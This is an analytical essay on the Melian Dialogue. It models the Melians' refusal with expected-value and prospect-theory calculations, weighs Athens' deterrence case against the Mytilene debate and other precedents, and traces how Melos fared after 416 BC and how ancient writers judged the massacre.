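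Nobody has shown that any of these writers influenced another. Thucydides wrote before Plato, so Plato could have borrowed from him, but Plato never names him. Thucydides could have read Antiphon. He praises an Antiphon who organised an oligarchic coup in Athens in 411 (8.68), but scholars still dispute whether this man wrote *On Truth*. Ostwald finds the contrast between nature and law in Aristophanes' comedies and Euripides' tragedies from the 420s, so an Athenian could have learned of it at the theatre.

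## Were the Melians irrational to refuse?

Whether the Melian leaders were irrational to refuse depends on what they could have known in the summer of 416 and what they cared about. The envoys treated refusal as folly, and the Athenians destroyed the city within months, but a reasonable gamble can also end badly.

### The choice in numbers

Let freedom be worth 1 to the Melians and destruction 0, and let *s* be the value of submitting on the terms Athens offered, as a tribute-paying ally. If *s* is 0.9, submission is almost as good as freedom, and if *s* is 0.1, submission is hardly better than destruction. Let *p* be the chance that Melos stays free if it refuses.

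Submitting gives the Melians *s* for certain. Refusing gives them 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, so it is worth *p* on average. Refusing is therefore the better choice if *p* is greater than *s*. If *s* is 0.5, refusing is better only if the Melians have a more than even chance of keeping their freedom.

This assumes that every failed resistance ends in destruction, although besieged cities often surrendered on terms. Let *r* be the chance that Melos could still get the terms it had turned down if its resistance failed. Refusing is then worth *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *s*, and is better than submitting if *p* is greater than *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rs*). If *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, *p* need only exceed 0.375.

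| Value of subjection (*s*) | Chance of freedom needed if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.4 | If *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can measure what freedom was worth to a Melian.

*The Melian Dilemma* (Dal Borgo 2019) gives the Melians a payoff of 1 for independence, −1 for destruction and *x* for subjection, and suggests 0.2 or 0.6 as possible values of *x*. These equal 0.6 and 0.8 on the scale used here, so resistance would make sense only if the Melians had very good odds of staying independent. But the model follows the Athenian view that refusal leads straight to destruction, so the Melians should accept anything better than that. Athens gets 1 − *x* if they submit and nothing if it has to destroy them. Both sides would therefore gain from a deal, which makes the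 refusal puzzling.

### What chance did they have?

The Melians' main hope was Sparta, and its record was poor. In 427 a Spartan fleet sailed to help Mytilene against Athens but arrived after the city had surrendered. When Nicias ravaged Melos the next year, Thucydides mentions no Spartan response. In 425 Sparta handed over about sixty ships during a truce at Pylos, and Athens kept them.

Sparta was also reluctant to break its treaty with Athens, although Athens still held Pylos, which it had promised to return. According to 7.18, the Spartans felt they had been in the wrong at the start of the war because they had refused arbitration, and they blamed this for their later misfortunes. The Melian leaders may not have known that, but they could see how much Sparta was putting up with.

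A diversion by land was more likely than a rescue by sea, since Brasidas had marched north and done Athens great damage. But the cities he reached were ready to change sides, and the campaign had taken him months.

The walls of Melos were strong enough to keep the Athenians out until the winter, and the Melians twice captured part of the siege wall. Dal Borgo points out that Athens took the city with far more difficulty than its envoys had suggested. Still, walls mainly delayed defeat. The island of Thasos held out against Athens into a third year in the 460s and then surrendered. Delay helped only if something else drew the Athenians away, as had happened in 426.

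The Melians also said that fortune had preserved their city for seven hundred years. This was weak evidence about the present danger, because for most of that time nobody in the Aegean had a navy like Athens's. Other islanders' wars with Athens since the founding of the Delian League were a better guide. Naxos, Thasos, Aegina, Samos and Mytilene had all lost.

In the dialogue, the Athenian envoys dismiss the Melians' hopes one at a time, but several small chances can add up. If a Spartan rescue had a 5 per cent chance of saving Melos, a diversion 5 per cent and Athenian impatience 10 per cent, and the three were independent, their combined chance would be about 19 per cent, though even that looks generous.

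The value of *r* was harder to guess. Thasos and Samos had survived as subjects of Athens after long sieges, but in 421 the Athenians had killed the men of Scione, a rebel city in the north. The envoys threatened destruction, but they had good reason to make a late surrender sound hopeless. If the Melians thought the threat was mostly bluff and put *r* at 0.8, a 19 per cent chance of freedom would just about justify refusing when *s* is 0.5, but if they put *r* at 0.4, that chance would be far too low.

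The chance of getting terms probably also fell as Athens lost more men and spent more money on the siege. Holding out until the winter was a separate decision from refusing in the summer, and it is harder to defend. The first sortie had brought grain into the city and shown that the siege would be expensive, so the Melians were perhaps in the best position to bargain just after it, though Thucydides does not report that they tried.

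### Whose freedom, and whose risk?

As stated, the terms of subjection were tolerable. As Bosworth understands the offer, the Melians would have kept their land and institutions. A farmer who had never held office might have noticed little change apart from the tribute.

The leaders who made the decision had more to lose by submitting than ordinary Melians did. Bosworth thinks they kept the envoys away from the people because some of the people would have favoured surrender. He compares the leaders with the government of Mantinea, which in the fourth century refused to let the Spartan king Agesilaus address its assembly. He thinks the later treachery inside Melos supports this view of popular opinion, though it does not confirm it.

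Suppose the leaders valued subjection at 0.1, most other Melians valued it at 0.7, and everybody agreed that the chance of staying free was 0.15. Ignoring any late surrender, refusal was a sensible gamble for the leaders and a very bad one for the rest. The leaders risked their own lives, but they also risked the freedom of women and children, whom nobody consulted and whom an open assembly would not have consulted either.

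Serafim (2026), in *Project Fear*, calls this a principal–agent problem, in which those who act for a group may want something different from the group. He adds that the traitors also acted for themselves when they privately decided that surviving mattered more than the council's policy of resistance.

### Honour and hope

The Melians said that submitting without a struggle would be cowardly (5.100). If honour matters for its own sake, resisting has some value, *h*, however it ends, and refusing is the better choice if *p* + *h* is greater than *s*. If the chance of freedom, *p*, is 0.15 and the value of submitting, *s*, is 0.5, *h* would have to be more than 0.35. That is high but not absurd, since the Athenians themselves had abandoned their city to the Persians in 480 rather than submit and were still proud of it. Unlike the Melians, though, they had a large fleet and allies who were already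 fighting.

Honour probably does not fully explain the refusal. If the Melians had thought subjection as bad as death, they would not have needed to argue that the Cretan Sea was wide enough for Spartan help to get past the Athenians. They also surrendered unconditionally in the end instead of fighting to the last man, though by then hunger and treachery may have left them little choice.

The envoys blamed hope, which in the model means overestimating *p*. Serafim compares their diagnosis with Diodotus's speech in the debate over Mytilene, where he says that hope and desire are invisible but stronger than visible dangers (3.45). Diodotus drew a more humane conclusion than the envoys did. He argued that because hope would always lead some cities to revolt, the threat of death would not stop them, and Athens should leave rebels a reason to surrender early.

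The Melians could have accepted that their hopes were risky and still refused. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) reports a similar result from a computer analysis of the dialogue. Huntsman used one language model to reduce the dialogue to twelve propositions and another to rate how well they fitted together, then split them into the two groups that conflicted most. The split put the Athenian warning about hope with the Melian claims, and the Melian warning that aggression makes enemies with the Athenian ones. The method measures consistency, not truth, so it doesn't show how good the Melians' chances were.

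### When every choice looks like a loss

Another explanation is prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risks in practice, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and tend to play safe with gains but gamble to avoid losses. In one experiment, 80 per cent of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, although its average loss was larger. People also tend to give small chances too much weight and large ones too little.

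Josiah Ober and Tomer Perry applied prospect theory to the *History* in *Thucydides as a Prospect Theorist* (2014). Dal Borgo cites their argument that hope in Thucydides goes with overestimating the benefits of unlikely successes. The Melians' remark that surrender would end all hope at once (5.102) fits the theory well, since they reject a loss because it is certain.

A later version of the theory, from 1992, lets us put rough numbers on this. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the Melians measure from the freedom they already have. Subjection is then a loss of 0.5 and destruction a loss of 1. In the theory, a loss of size *x* counts as *x* to the power 0.88, so subjection counts as 0.54. A loss with probability *q* gets this weight:

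*w*(*q*) = *q*^0.69 / (*q*^0.69 + (1 − *q*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The gamble feels as bad as submission when *w*(*q*) is 0.54, where the chance of destruction is about 64 per cent. The Melians would therefore refuse with only about a 36 per cent chance of staying free, instead of the 50 per cent they would need if they compared average outcomes.

If the Melians instead measure outcomes from destruction, survival counts as a gain. The formula then uses 0.61 in place of 0.69, and they would want about a 71 per cent chance of freedom before refusing.

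| Value of subjection (*s*) | Chance needed, comparing averages | Measuring losses from freedom | Measuring gains from destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The table leaves out the possibility of a late surrender. The exponents come from a small group of students choosing between sums of money, so they are unlikely to fit a Greek council under threat exactly.

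The envoys' approach makes sense as an attempt to move the Melians' reference point. They kept telling the Melians to look at the danger in front of them and to count survival as a benefit. But when the Melians called submission slavery, the envoys did not dispute the word, which was probably a mistake. With *s* at 0.2 and freedom as the reference point, a 7 per cent chance is enough to make refusal attractive, whereas with *s* at 0.8 the theory makes little difference. The theory explains the refusal best if the Melians already saw subjection as an almost total loss.

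Serafim argues that threats like the Athenians' can backfire in this way, by making the safe option look like certain ruin. He does not consider the Melians' response irrational, because in his view they still pursued what they wanted while hope changed their estimate of the odds. This seems too generous. Someone who acts consistently on an inflated estimate is still making a mistake, and so is someone whose choice changes when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. A Melian who simply hated subjection would be making neither mistake, but we can't tell from the refusal alone which kind of Melian was in charge.

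### Would Athens have stopped there?

So far *s* has been the value of the terms as offered, but the Melians also had to consider whether Athens would keep to them. Suppose the terms were worth 0.5 if Athens kept them, but there was a 40 per cent chance that it would later impose terms worth only 0.1. Submission would then be worth 0.34.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this worry to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. A state that gives in may acquire a reputation for giving in, which invites further demands. The stronger side can make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much giving in would hurt the target, so they offer too little. In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the underlying problem is that a coercer wants the largest possible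 concession without war, but larger demands make war more likely.

His example is Finland. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union asked it for territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. The Finns lost more land than Moscow had first demanded but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

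Melos fits this explanation only in part. Finland could have given up some land and kept an army to resist the next demand, but Athens was asking Melos for its independence outright, which would have left less to demand later. The obvious exception was the tribute, which Athens could raise later, as it had done across the empire in 425/4. The envoys could have offered to fix the sum, or either side could have suggested that Melos pay to stay neutral, but nobody in the dialogue proposes either.

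A threat also needs a believable promise not to hurt those who comply, as Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. The envoys had undermined their own promise at 5.89 by claiming that the strong do what they can, which left only self-interest to hold Athens to its terms once Melos had submitted. They did offer some reassurance by saying that Athens would profit from sparing Melos, but this would not have reassured the Melians about how much profit Athens would want.

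Modern evidence suggests that such refusals are not unusual. In theory, two states that agree about who would win a war should be able to settle, because the weaker can hand over roughly what it would lose and both save the cost of fighting. Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, ask why weak states still resist. They test four explanations:

- The weaker state doubts that the stronger one will carry out its threat.
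- It expects guerrilla resistance to make an occupation cost more than it is worth.
- It places special value on sovereignty or territory.
- Its political institutions make it hard to concede.

Allen and Fordham's analysis of two databases, one of militarized disputes between states and one of international crises, supports the explanations based on doubtful threats and on what states value. According to Poliscidata's summary of the study, *Why Weak States Refuse Powerful Demands*, weaker states resisted more often when the threat looked less credible and when sovereignty or territory was at stake.

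Both conditions may have applied at Melos. Athens was demanding the city's sovereignty, and it had twice failed to enforce its demands, once when Nicias sailed away and once when the Melians did not pay. The Melian leaders could have expected a third failure, although an army that had come to stay should have made them less confident. The comparison has limits because databases of disputes and crises miss weak states that give way before anyone makes an open threat, so they may make resistance look more common than it is.

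### Was Athens giving humane advice?

Submission was probably the better choice for most Melians, given what their leaders knew that summer. Refusal was defensible for someone who hated subjection or expected to get terms later, but the leaders had little reason to expect Sparta to save them.

Bosworth goes further and argues that the envoys were urging a humane course. In his view, the dialogue is mainly about the Melians' dilemma, not the morality of the empire. With the expedition already sent, the island's only real choice was to submit or be besieged. If the leaders accepted the terms, nobody would be killed and no property damaged. Bosworth contrasts the envoys' blunt language with the far more lurid threats that Shakespeare's Henry V makes against Harfleur. He also notes that even the commentator A. W. Gomme found "almost a sincerity" in the envoys' final appeal.

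The obvious reply is that the danger came from Athens. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he won't return their child unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend could give the same advice in good faith. It is discreditable coming from the kidnapper because he is holding the child and could let the child go.

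Bosworth defends the envoys on the ground that they had no power to let Melos go, which would make them more like the friend. But the envoys never say this. They speak of "our" empire and "our" subjects, defend the conquest as good policy, and present Athenian rule over the weak as a law of nature while treating the Melians as free to choose. Their advice may still have been right, just as the parents may be right to pay, but that would not make the Melians to blame for what Athens did when they refused.

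## Did Athens' own interest require the destruction of Melos?

The Athenian envoys asked the Melians to leave justice aside and talk about interest, so it is fair to judge Athens' policy by that standard. The envoys made a reasonable but incomplete case for bringing Melos under Athenian control, but no case for killing its men after the city surrendered.

### The deterrence argument

The envoys' reasoning at 5.95–99 comes down to four claims:

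1. Athens' subjects would revolt if they thought they could succeed.
2. They judge their chances by how strong Athens looks.
3. They see an independent island as a sign that Athens is too weak to conquer it.
4. Conquering Melos will therefore make revolts elsewhere less likely.

Events earlier in the war support the first two claims. After Brasidas took Amphipolis in the winter of 424/3, subject cities sent him secret messages, each wanting to be the first to revolt. Thucydides says they badly underestimated Athenian power, partly because Athens had just lost a battle in Boeotia (4.108). But he also says Brasidas' mild terms encouraged them, so they cared about what a revolt would bring as well as whether Athens could stop it.

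The third claim is weaker. Melos had stayed outside the Athenian alliance for some sixty years, and Thucydides never gives its independence as a reason for anyone's revolt. The conclusions Athens' subjects would draw from that independence also depend on how they expect a strong Athens to behave.

Suppose a subject thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Athens is strong, and that a weak Athens would still manage to take Melos 40 per cent of the time. The subject's confidence in Athenian strength should then change as follows:

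| How often a strong Athens would take Melos | Confidence if Athens leaves Melos alone | Confidence if Athens takes Melos |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of the time | 40 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent of the time | 77 per cent | 83 per cent |

If people expect a strong Athens to take nearly everything it can, sparing Melos looks like weakness. They would learn very little from the conquest if they knew that Athens often leaves harmless neighbours alone. The envoys' doctrine that everyone rules wherever they can (5.105) therefore made restraint more damaging to Athens.

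Athens had also made Melos more conspicuous by raiding it in 426 and then demanding tribute that it never collected. This gave Athens little reason to make a third attempt, but a real reason to finish it once it had begun, because sailing away would have looked worse than never having come.

The envoys could have made a better argument from the island's harbour. In the winter of 412/11, twenty-seven Peloponnesian ships bound for Asia Minor put in at Melos and found ten Athenian ships there. They captured three without their crews and burned them, but the others escaped and warned the Athenian fleet at Samos. The Peloponnesians had to take a longer route by way of Crete (8.39). An independent Melos might have sheltered them. But Athens could have used the harbour just as well if it had spared the Melians and made them pay tribute.

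### What was left to gain after the surrender?

Before the surrender, Athens could use the threat of destruction to make the Melians give in. The envoys said that Athens would profit by not destroying them (5.93). After the surrender, the Melians were no longer resisting. Athens could instead have pulled down their walls, taken hostages, installed a garrison and collected tribute.

Killing the men and selling everyone else brought Athens some money and cleared land for 500 Athenian settlers, who were probably more loyal than the Melians would have been. But it also destroyed the community that Athens had wanted to tax. The remaining argument for the massacre is that it would frighten other cities. The envoys never say that this required a massacre, only that the "subjection" of Melos would make Athens safer (5.97). But the Athenians had heard an argument for massacre eleven years earlier,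 when they debated what to do with Mytilene.

### Cleon and Diodotus

Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, revolted from Athens in 428. It had its own fleet and paid no tribute, so it was among the most privileged of the allies. Its oligarchic government led the revolt. By the next summer food was running out, and a Spartan officer in the city, Salaethus, gave the common people heavy armour for an attack on the besiegers. Once armed, they threatened to make terms with Athens themselves unless the authorities shared out the food. The government then surrendered to the Athenian general Paches, on condition that he harm nobody until the Athenians had heard its envoys.

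The Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill all the adult men of Mytilene and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day many citizens thought the decision monstrous, and the assembly met again.

Cleon, who had proposed the decree, defended it. He told the Athenians that their empire was a tyranny over unwilling subjects, who obeyed because Athens was strong and not because they were grateful. He said that Mytilene had no excuse, since Athens had treated it so well, and that its common people had joined the revolt. He argued that if Athens punished cities that chose to revolt as lightly as those that an enemy forced into it, every city would revolt on the slightest pretext, since success would bring freedom and failure "nothing so very terrible" (3.39, in Crawley's translation). Athens would lose lives and money in one siege after another, and win only ruined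 towns that could pay it nothing.

Cleon claimed that the massacre was both just and useful. Diodotus, who spoke against him, set justice aside almost as firmly as the envoys at Melos later did. He said that the assembly was not a court, and that even if the Mytileneans were completely guilty he would not advise killing them unless it benefited Athens. He gave three main reasons why it would not:

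- The death penalty does not prevent revolts, because nobody rebels without expecting to succeed.
- A city that expects the same fate whether it surrenders early or late will hold out to the end. Athens will pay for a longer siege and capture a ruin, whereas a city that gives up early can repay the cost and go on paying tribute.
- The common people in the subject cities are friendly to Athens. If it kills the people of Mytilene, who forced the surrender, oligarchs elsewhere will have their own people behind them from the start of any revolt.

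Both speakers thus worried that Athens would win back ruined towns, but Cleon wanted to prevent revolts, while Diodotus wanted to end them sooner. If killing everyone doubles what each revolt costs Athens, the policy saves money only if it cuts the number of revolts by more than half. The siege of Potidaea alone, a rebel city in the north, had cost 2,000 talents, more than three years of payments from the allies at the rate Pericles gave in 431.

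Diodotus probably exaggerated when he said that harsh penalties were useless, since someone who expects to win may still think about what happens if he loses. But Athens already punished failed rebels by taking their ships and land and executing their leaders, so Cleon needed to show that the extra fear from killing everyone would prevent many more revolts. He offered no evidence for this, and Diodotus' point about surrender holds even if fear keeps some cities obedient.

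Thucydides reports that the show of hands was almost equal, but Diodotus won. The ship carrying the first order had a lead of about a day and a night. The Mytilenean envoys gave the crew of a second ship wine and barley cakes and promised them large rewards if they got there in time. The men ate as they rowed and slept in turns. According to Thucydides, the first crew had not hurried on such an errand. The second ship arrived after Paches had read the decree, as he was about to carry it out.

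Athens still punished Mytilene harshly. On Cleon's motion it executed the men whom Paches had sent to Athens as ringleaders, a little over a thousand according to the manuscripts, though some scholars suspect a copying error. It also demolished Mytilene's walls, took its fleet, and divided most of the land on Lesbos into 3,000 plots. It set aside 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenians, while the Lesbians farmed the land and paid a yearly rent of two minas per plot. The 2,700 Athenian plots would have brought in 90 talents a year, six times what Athens had demanded from Melos, and that income depended on leaving the farmers alive.

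Diodotus' argument applies to Melos with little change. The Athenians killed all the men they captured, including those who had no say in refusing the terms, and Thucydides mentions no exception for whoever had betrayed the city to them. An oligarch in another besieged city could now tell his people that opening the gates would not save them.

### Potidaea, Plataea and Scione

Neither side at Melos could be sure what a surrender would bring, because the earlier cases pointed in different directions.

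| City | Captor and date | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Potidaea | Athens, winter 430/29 | They left with a little money and the clothes they wore |
| Mytilene | Athens, 427 | Athens executed the ringleaders and spared the rest |
| Plataea | Sparta, 427 | Sparta killed at least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians, and enslaved the women |
| Torone | Athens, 422 | Athens enslaved the women and children, and held the men until their release after the peace |
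| Scione | Athens, 421 | Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children |

The Potidaeans surrendered on terms after a siege so severe that some of them had eaten the dead. The Athenians at home blamed their generals for granting terms without instructions, because they thought the city would soon have had to surrender unconditionally. Any general on Melos who remembered this had a reason not to be generous on his own authority.

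The Spartans at first offered Plataea, a small Boeotian city allied to Athens and close to Athenian territory, the neutrality that Melos would later ask for. The Plataeans could receive both sides as friends and fight for neither. They consulted Athens, which promised to help them, and they refused the offer, but the promised help did not save them. When the starving garrison surrendered on the promise of a fair trial, five Spartan judges asked each man whether he had done Sparta or its allies any service in the war, and had him killed when he said no. Thucydides thinks the Spartans did this mainly to please Thebes, which was Plataea's enemy and a useful ally to Sparta (3.68).

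Thucydides does not report that Sparta lost any allies over the killings at Plataea, which counts against the view that such killings always backfire. But in the same summer the Spartan admiral Alcidas killed most of the prisoners he had taken along the coast of Asia Minor. The dead men had been unwilling allies of Athens, the people Sparta claimed to be freeing. Some Samian exiles told Alcidas that he was making more enemies than friends, and he was persuaded to release some of the prisoners he still had (3.32).

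Scione was the closest precedent for Melos. It went over to Brasidas in 423, two days after Athens and Sparta had agreed a truce, and the Athenians were furious that even people who were practically islanders now dared to revolt. On Cleon's motion they voted to destroy the city and kill its inhabitants before the siege had begun. Scione held out for about two years. Its neighbour Mende also revolted, but fell within days after its common people turned on the Peloponnesian troops. Athenian soldiers sacked the town, but Athens let the Mendaeans keep their constitution and try their own rebels. The contrast fits Diodotus' argument, though Mende's internal quarrel may explain most of the difference.

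In 421, Sparta swore to a peace that provided for the release of the Peloponnesian soldiers trapped in Scione but left Athens free to do as it liked with the city itself. The Melians expected Sparta to save them for the sake of its reputation, but these terms should have made them doubt that it would.

By 416 every subject of Athens also knew from Scione how harshly Athens could punish a failed revolt. Destroying Melos could remind them of this, but they could learn little more from it. It did extend the punishment from rebels to a city that had never belonged to the empire, a distinction the Melians had raised at 5.96.

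### Did it work?

Thucydides reports no revolt among Athens' island subjects between the fall of Melos and the Athenian defeat in Sicily in 413. But he also reports none in the decade before Melos fell, when its independence was supposedly a dangerous example to them. The conquest had no obvious effect on the northern mainland. In 415 Nicias reminded the assembly that Athens had still not subdued the Chalcidians there after years of revolt (6.10).

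After the defeat in Sicily, Athens' subjects "were ready, even beyond their power, to revolt" (Thucydides 8.2, trans. Dale). Envoys from Euboea and Lesbos approached the Spartan king Agis that winter, while Chios and Erythrae applied directly to Sparta. In 412 Chios revolted, followed by Erythrae, Clazomenae, Miletus and others. Chios had contributed six ships to the Athenian expedition against Melos, and Lesbos had contributed two, so both had seen Athens' warning at close range. A Chian fleet then brought Methymna and Mytilene, on Lesbos, into revolt, though Athens soon recaptured Mytilene.

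Mytilene, which Athens had spared, did not revolt again for fifteen years, and then only after an Athenian disaster. Cleon might have said that sparing the city had only given it the chance, but Methymna, which had stayed loyal in 428, revolted at the same time.

These events also give some support to Diodotus' view of the common people. The plotters at Chios hid their plans from most of the citizens. At Samos the common people overthrew the upper class with help from some Athenians, and Athens, now sure of their loyalty, granted the city independence (8.21). This is hard to reconcile with the envoys' claim that an independent island must make Athens look weak. Yet the Athenian general Phrynichus warned soon afterwards that the allies wanted freedom more than either democracy or oligarchy (8.48), so Diodotus may have counted too much on popular goodwill.

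The Melians warned that an attack on them would turn every neutral into an enemy (5.98). Thucydides says that after Athens' defeat in Sicily, neutral cities felt they should join the war against it even if nobody asked them, because they thought Athens would probably have attacked them next if it had won (8.2). The Melians were right that neutrals would reason in this way, but these cities were thinking about Sicily, and Thucydides does not say that Melos influenced them. The neutrals also waited until Athens looked beaten, so the Athenian envoys were partly right to expect mainland cities to be slow to act.

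Nobody can separate the effect of Melos from that of the defeat in Sicily, because we can't know what the subjects would have done if either had happened without the other. The massacre may have frightened them until Athens became too weak to frighten anyone. It may have made them hate Athens and wait for a safe moment to revolt. Or it may have made no difference, and they would have revolted after such a defeat anyway. Each of these would produce quiet until 413 and revolts afterwards. By then, Sparta also had a permanent fort in Athenian territory, and a Persian governor was offering to pay for Spartan forces in Asia Minor.

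## What became of Melos, and how did the Greeks judge the massacre?

The 500 Athenian settlers kept Melos for about ten years. In 405 BC the Spartan commander Lysander captured nearly all of the Athenian fleet on the beach at Aegospotami, in the Hellespont, so Athens could no longer protect anyone overseas. Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, his history of Greece from 411 to 362, writes that Lysander sent every Athenian he found abroad back to Athens, because a fuller city would run out of food sooner. On his way to blockade Athens, Lysander gave Aegina back to as many of its exiles as he could gather, and he did the same for the Melians. Plutarch, in *Life of Lysander*, adds that he also restored the people of Scione, and says that all the Greeks were pleased to see these exiles go home.

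The Melians did not regain their independence at once. According to the archaeologist Brian Sparkes, they returned to a government of ten men, with a Spartan garrison and a *harmost*, or military governor. This was closer control than Athens had demanded in 416, at least in the terms Thucydides reports. It probably did not last long, since Sparta lost command of the sea in 394, and the next year the Athenian admiral Conon used Melos as a base against the Spartan coast.

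Melos then carried on as a small independent state. An inscription from the 330s records that it quarrelled with Cimolus, an even smaller neighbour, over three islets. Both sides agreed to accept the judgment of Argos, which awarded the islets to Cimolus.

### How many Melians survived?

No ancient writer gives a number for the dead, and the two modern figures given here are guesses. History Today's *Might and Right* says the Athenians killed most of about 500 adults. Bosworth's *Athens and Melos* puts the whole population at not much more than 3,000, which would mean perhaps 750 grown men.

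Enough Melians were alive in 405 to form a working community. An eight-year-old boy whom the Athenians sold into slavery in the winter of 416/15 would have been eighteen by then, but no source explains how the enslaved could have got free and come home. So most of those who returned were probably people who had escaped or been away, and their families.

Bosworth suggests in the same article that some men escaped after the surrender. He assumes that the assembly in Athens decided the men's fate, as it had for Mytilene, and that the order took a week or two to arrive. The generals may have sympathized with Melians who had wanted to give in and let some of them disappear. This is possible, but Thucydides mentions neither the delay nor the sympathy.

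Thucydides says the Athenians killed the *hebontas* of Melos. If the word means men of military age, as in Warner's translation, they might have spared the old men. Schwartz (2026), in *Massacre in Magna Graecia*, interprets it this way when describing a massacre at Entella, in Sicily, in 404, and at Sparta a related term covered men in their twenties. But for both Melos and Scione, Thucydides says only that the Athenians killed the *hebontas* and enslaved the women and children. He seems to be accounting for the whole population, so he probably meant all the grown men.

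### From the theatre to the orators

Euripides' *Trojan Women* is the earliest work that may respond to the massacre. Troy has fallen and its men are dead, and the captive women wait to learn which Greek will own each of them. Scholars usually date the play to the spring of 415, a month or two after Melos surrendered. APGRD, an Oxford database of ancient drama in performance, takes this date from Aelian, a Roman writing some six centuries later, who reports that Euripides came second that year. Most scholars keep Aelian's date, although a scene in Aristophanes' *Wasps*, from 422, looks a little like a parody of Cassandra's entrance with a torch. If it is one, *Trojan Women* is at least seven years older.

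For much of the twentieth century classicists thought the reference to Melos was obvious. Gilbert Norwood wrote in 1948 that no spectator could doubt it. *Did Euripides Expect the Audience of His Troades to Think of Melos?*, a conference abstract, traces this consensus back to 1900 and describes how it broke down. In 1980 Ruth Scodel worked out roughly how long a tragedy took to prepare, and concluded that Euripides must have written his well before the siege began. The abstract adds several more objections:

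- Many tragedies dealt with the aftermath of a city's fall, so another one would not have made the audience suspect a message.
- The characters repeatedly say that the gods destroyed Troy, which a poet trying to shame Athens would have avoided.
- They also blame Helen, who has no counterpart at Melos.

The timing is the best of these arguments, but it counts only against Euripides having planned the reference. An audience that had just heard the news could have thought of Melos anyway. The point about the gods is weaker, because the play opens with Athena and Poseidon agreeing to wreck the victorious Greeks on their way home. Euripides also didn't need Melos as a model, since Athens had treated Scione the same way six years earlier. Still, the play is poor evidence of what Athenians thought about Melos, and Noé (2021), in *Melos, o de la destrucción total*, goes too far in treating the play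 as a direct comparison between the two cities.

Aristophanes certainly refers to Melos in *Birds*, produced in the spring of 414. An Athenian persuades the birds to build a city in the sky that will block the smoke of sacrifices, which feeds the gods. He promises that this will destroy the gods with a "Melian famine" (line 186). The phrase became proverbial, and a tenth-century Byzantine encyclopaedia has an entry for it. *Athens and Melos* calls the joke callous, and the abstract on Euripides cites it as a sign that Athenians felt complacent. One line of comedy can't establish what a city felt, and this one is about the hunger, not the killings. But Aristophanes evidently expected people to laugh at it a little over a year after the surrender.

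A speech against Alcibiades, which the manuscripts wrongly attribute to the orator Andocides, is the first work to name a culprit. The speaker claims that Alcibiades recommended enslaving the Melians, then bought one of the women and had a son by her. He tells the Athenians that they are horrified by such things in tragedies but take no notice when they happen in their own city. The speech is set in a debate held no later than the spring of 415, too early for such a child to have been born, so it is probably a later exercise.

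Plutarch repeats the story in his life of Alcibiades, some five centuries after the event, and says that Alcibiades supported the decree to kill the men. Bosworth doubts this, and Thucydides mentions no decree. The speech is better evidence for its author's own time, when a writer attacking Alcibiades thought a link with Melos would damage him.

The orator Isocrates defended Athens against this charge in his *Panegyricus* of about 380, which urged the Greeks to unite against Persia, with Athens sharing the lead. He admitted that people reproached the city for its treatment of Melos and Scione, but replied that punishing some who had fought against Athens was no sign of bad government, that cities which stayed loyal came to no such harm, and that nobody else had ruled so many cities more gently. Some forty years later, in the *Panathenaicus*, he answered the charge again, arguing that Sparta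 had destroyed larger and more important places.

Isocrates' defence works better for Scione than for Melos. Scione was an ally that had revolted, but Melos had never joined the alliance, so the safety of loyal allies was irrelevant. His claim that others behaved no better resembles the envoys' remark at 5.105 that anyone with the same power would do the same. Unlike the envoys, he was speaking to Greeks who expected a justification, and he tried to give one.

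### Athens expects the same treatment

Xenophon gives the harshest verdict. He was an Athenian who admired Sparta, lived for years in exile under its protection and disliked the radical democracy, so he had reasons to think badly of the Athenian empire. But he was a young man in 405 and may well have been in Athens on the night he describes.

The state ship *Paralus*, which had escaped from Aegospotami, brought the news after dark. Xenophon says that the wailing spread from the port of Piraeus up the long walls to the city as one man told another, and that nobody slept. People mourned the dead, but far more for themselves, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. Xenophon puts Melos first in a list that also includes Histiaea, Scione, Torone and Aegina. A little later he says that the Athenians had wronged the people of these small cities out of *hubris*, the insolent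 abuse of strength, and not in retaliation.

He presents this as what the Athenians were thinking. Even if he is right, the people who lay awake that night may have feared revenge without feeling remorse, and may simply have known what their enemies would say. They did at least recognise that what they had done to Melos would look terrible if done to them.

The Athenians then behaved much as the Melians had. They blocked every harbour but one, repaired the walls and prepared for a siege. Two Spartan kings camped outside the city while Lysander blockaded Piraeus with 150 ships. The Athenians had no fleet, no allies and no food coming in, but they refused to ask for peace even though people were already starving. When the grain ran out, they offered to become Sparta's allies if they could keep their walls. The ephors, Sparta's senior magistrates, told the envoys to go home and reconsider.

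Sparta wanted the Athenians to pull down ten stades, nearly two kilometres, of each long wall. A councillor named Archestratus advised accepting this, and the Athenians imprisoned him and banned any such proposal. The politician Theramenes then went to Lysander and stayed with him for more than three months. According to Xenophon, he was waiting for hunger to make the Athenians agree to anything.

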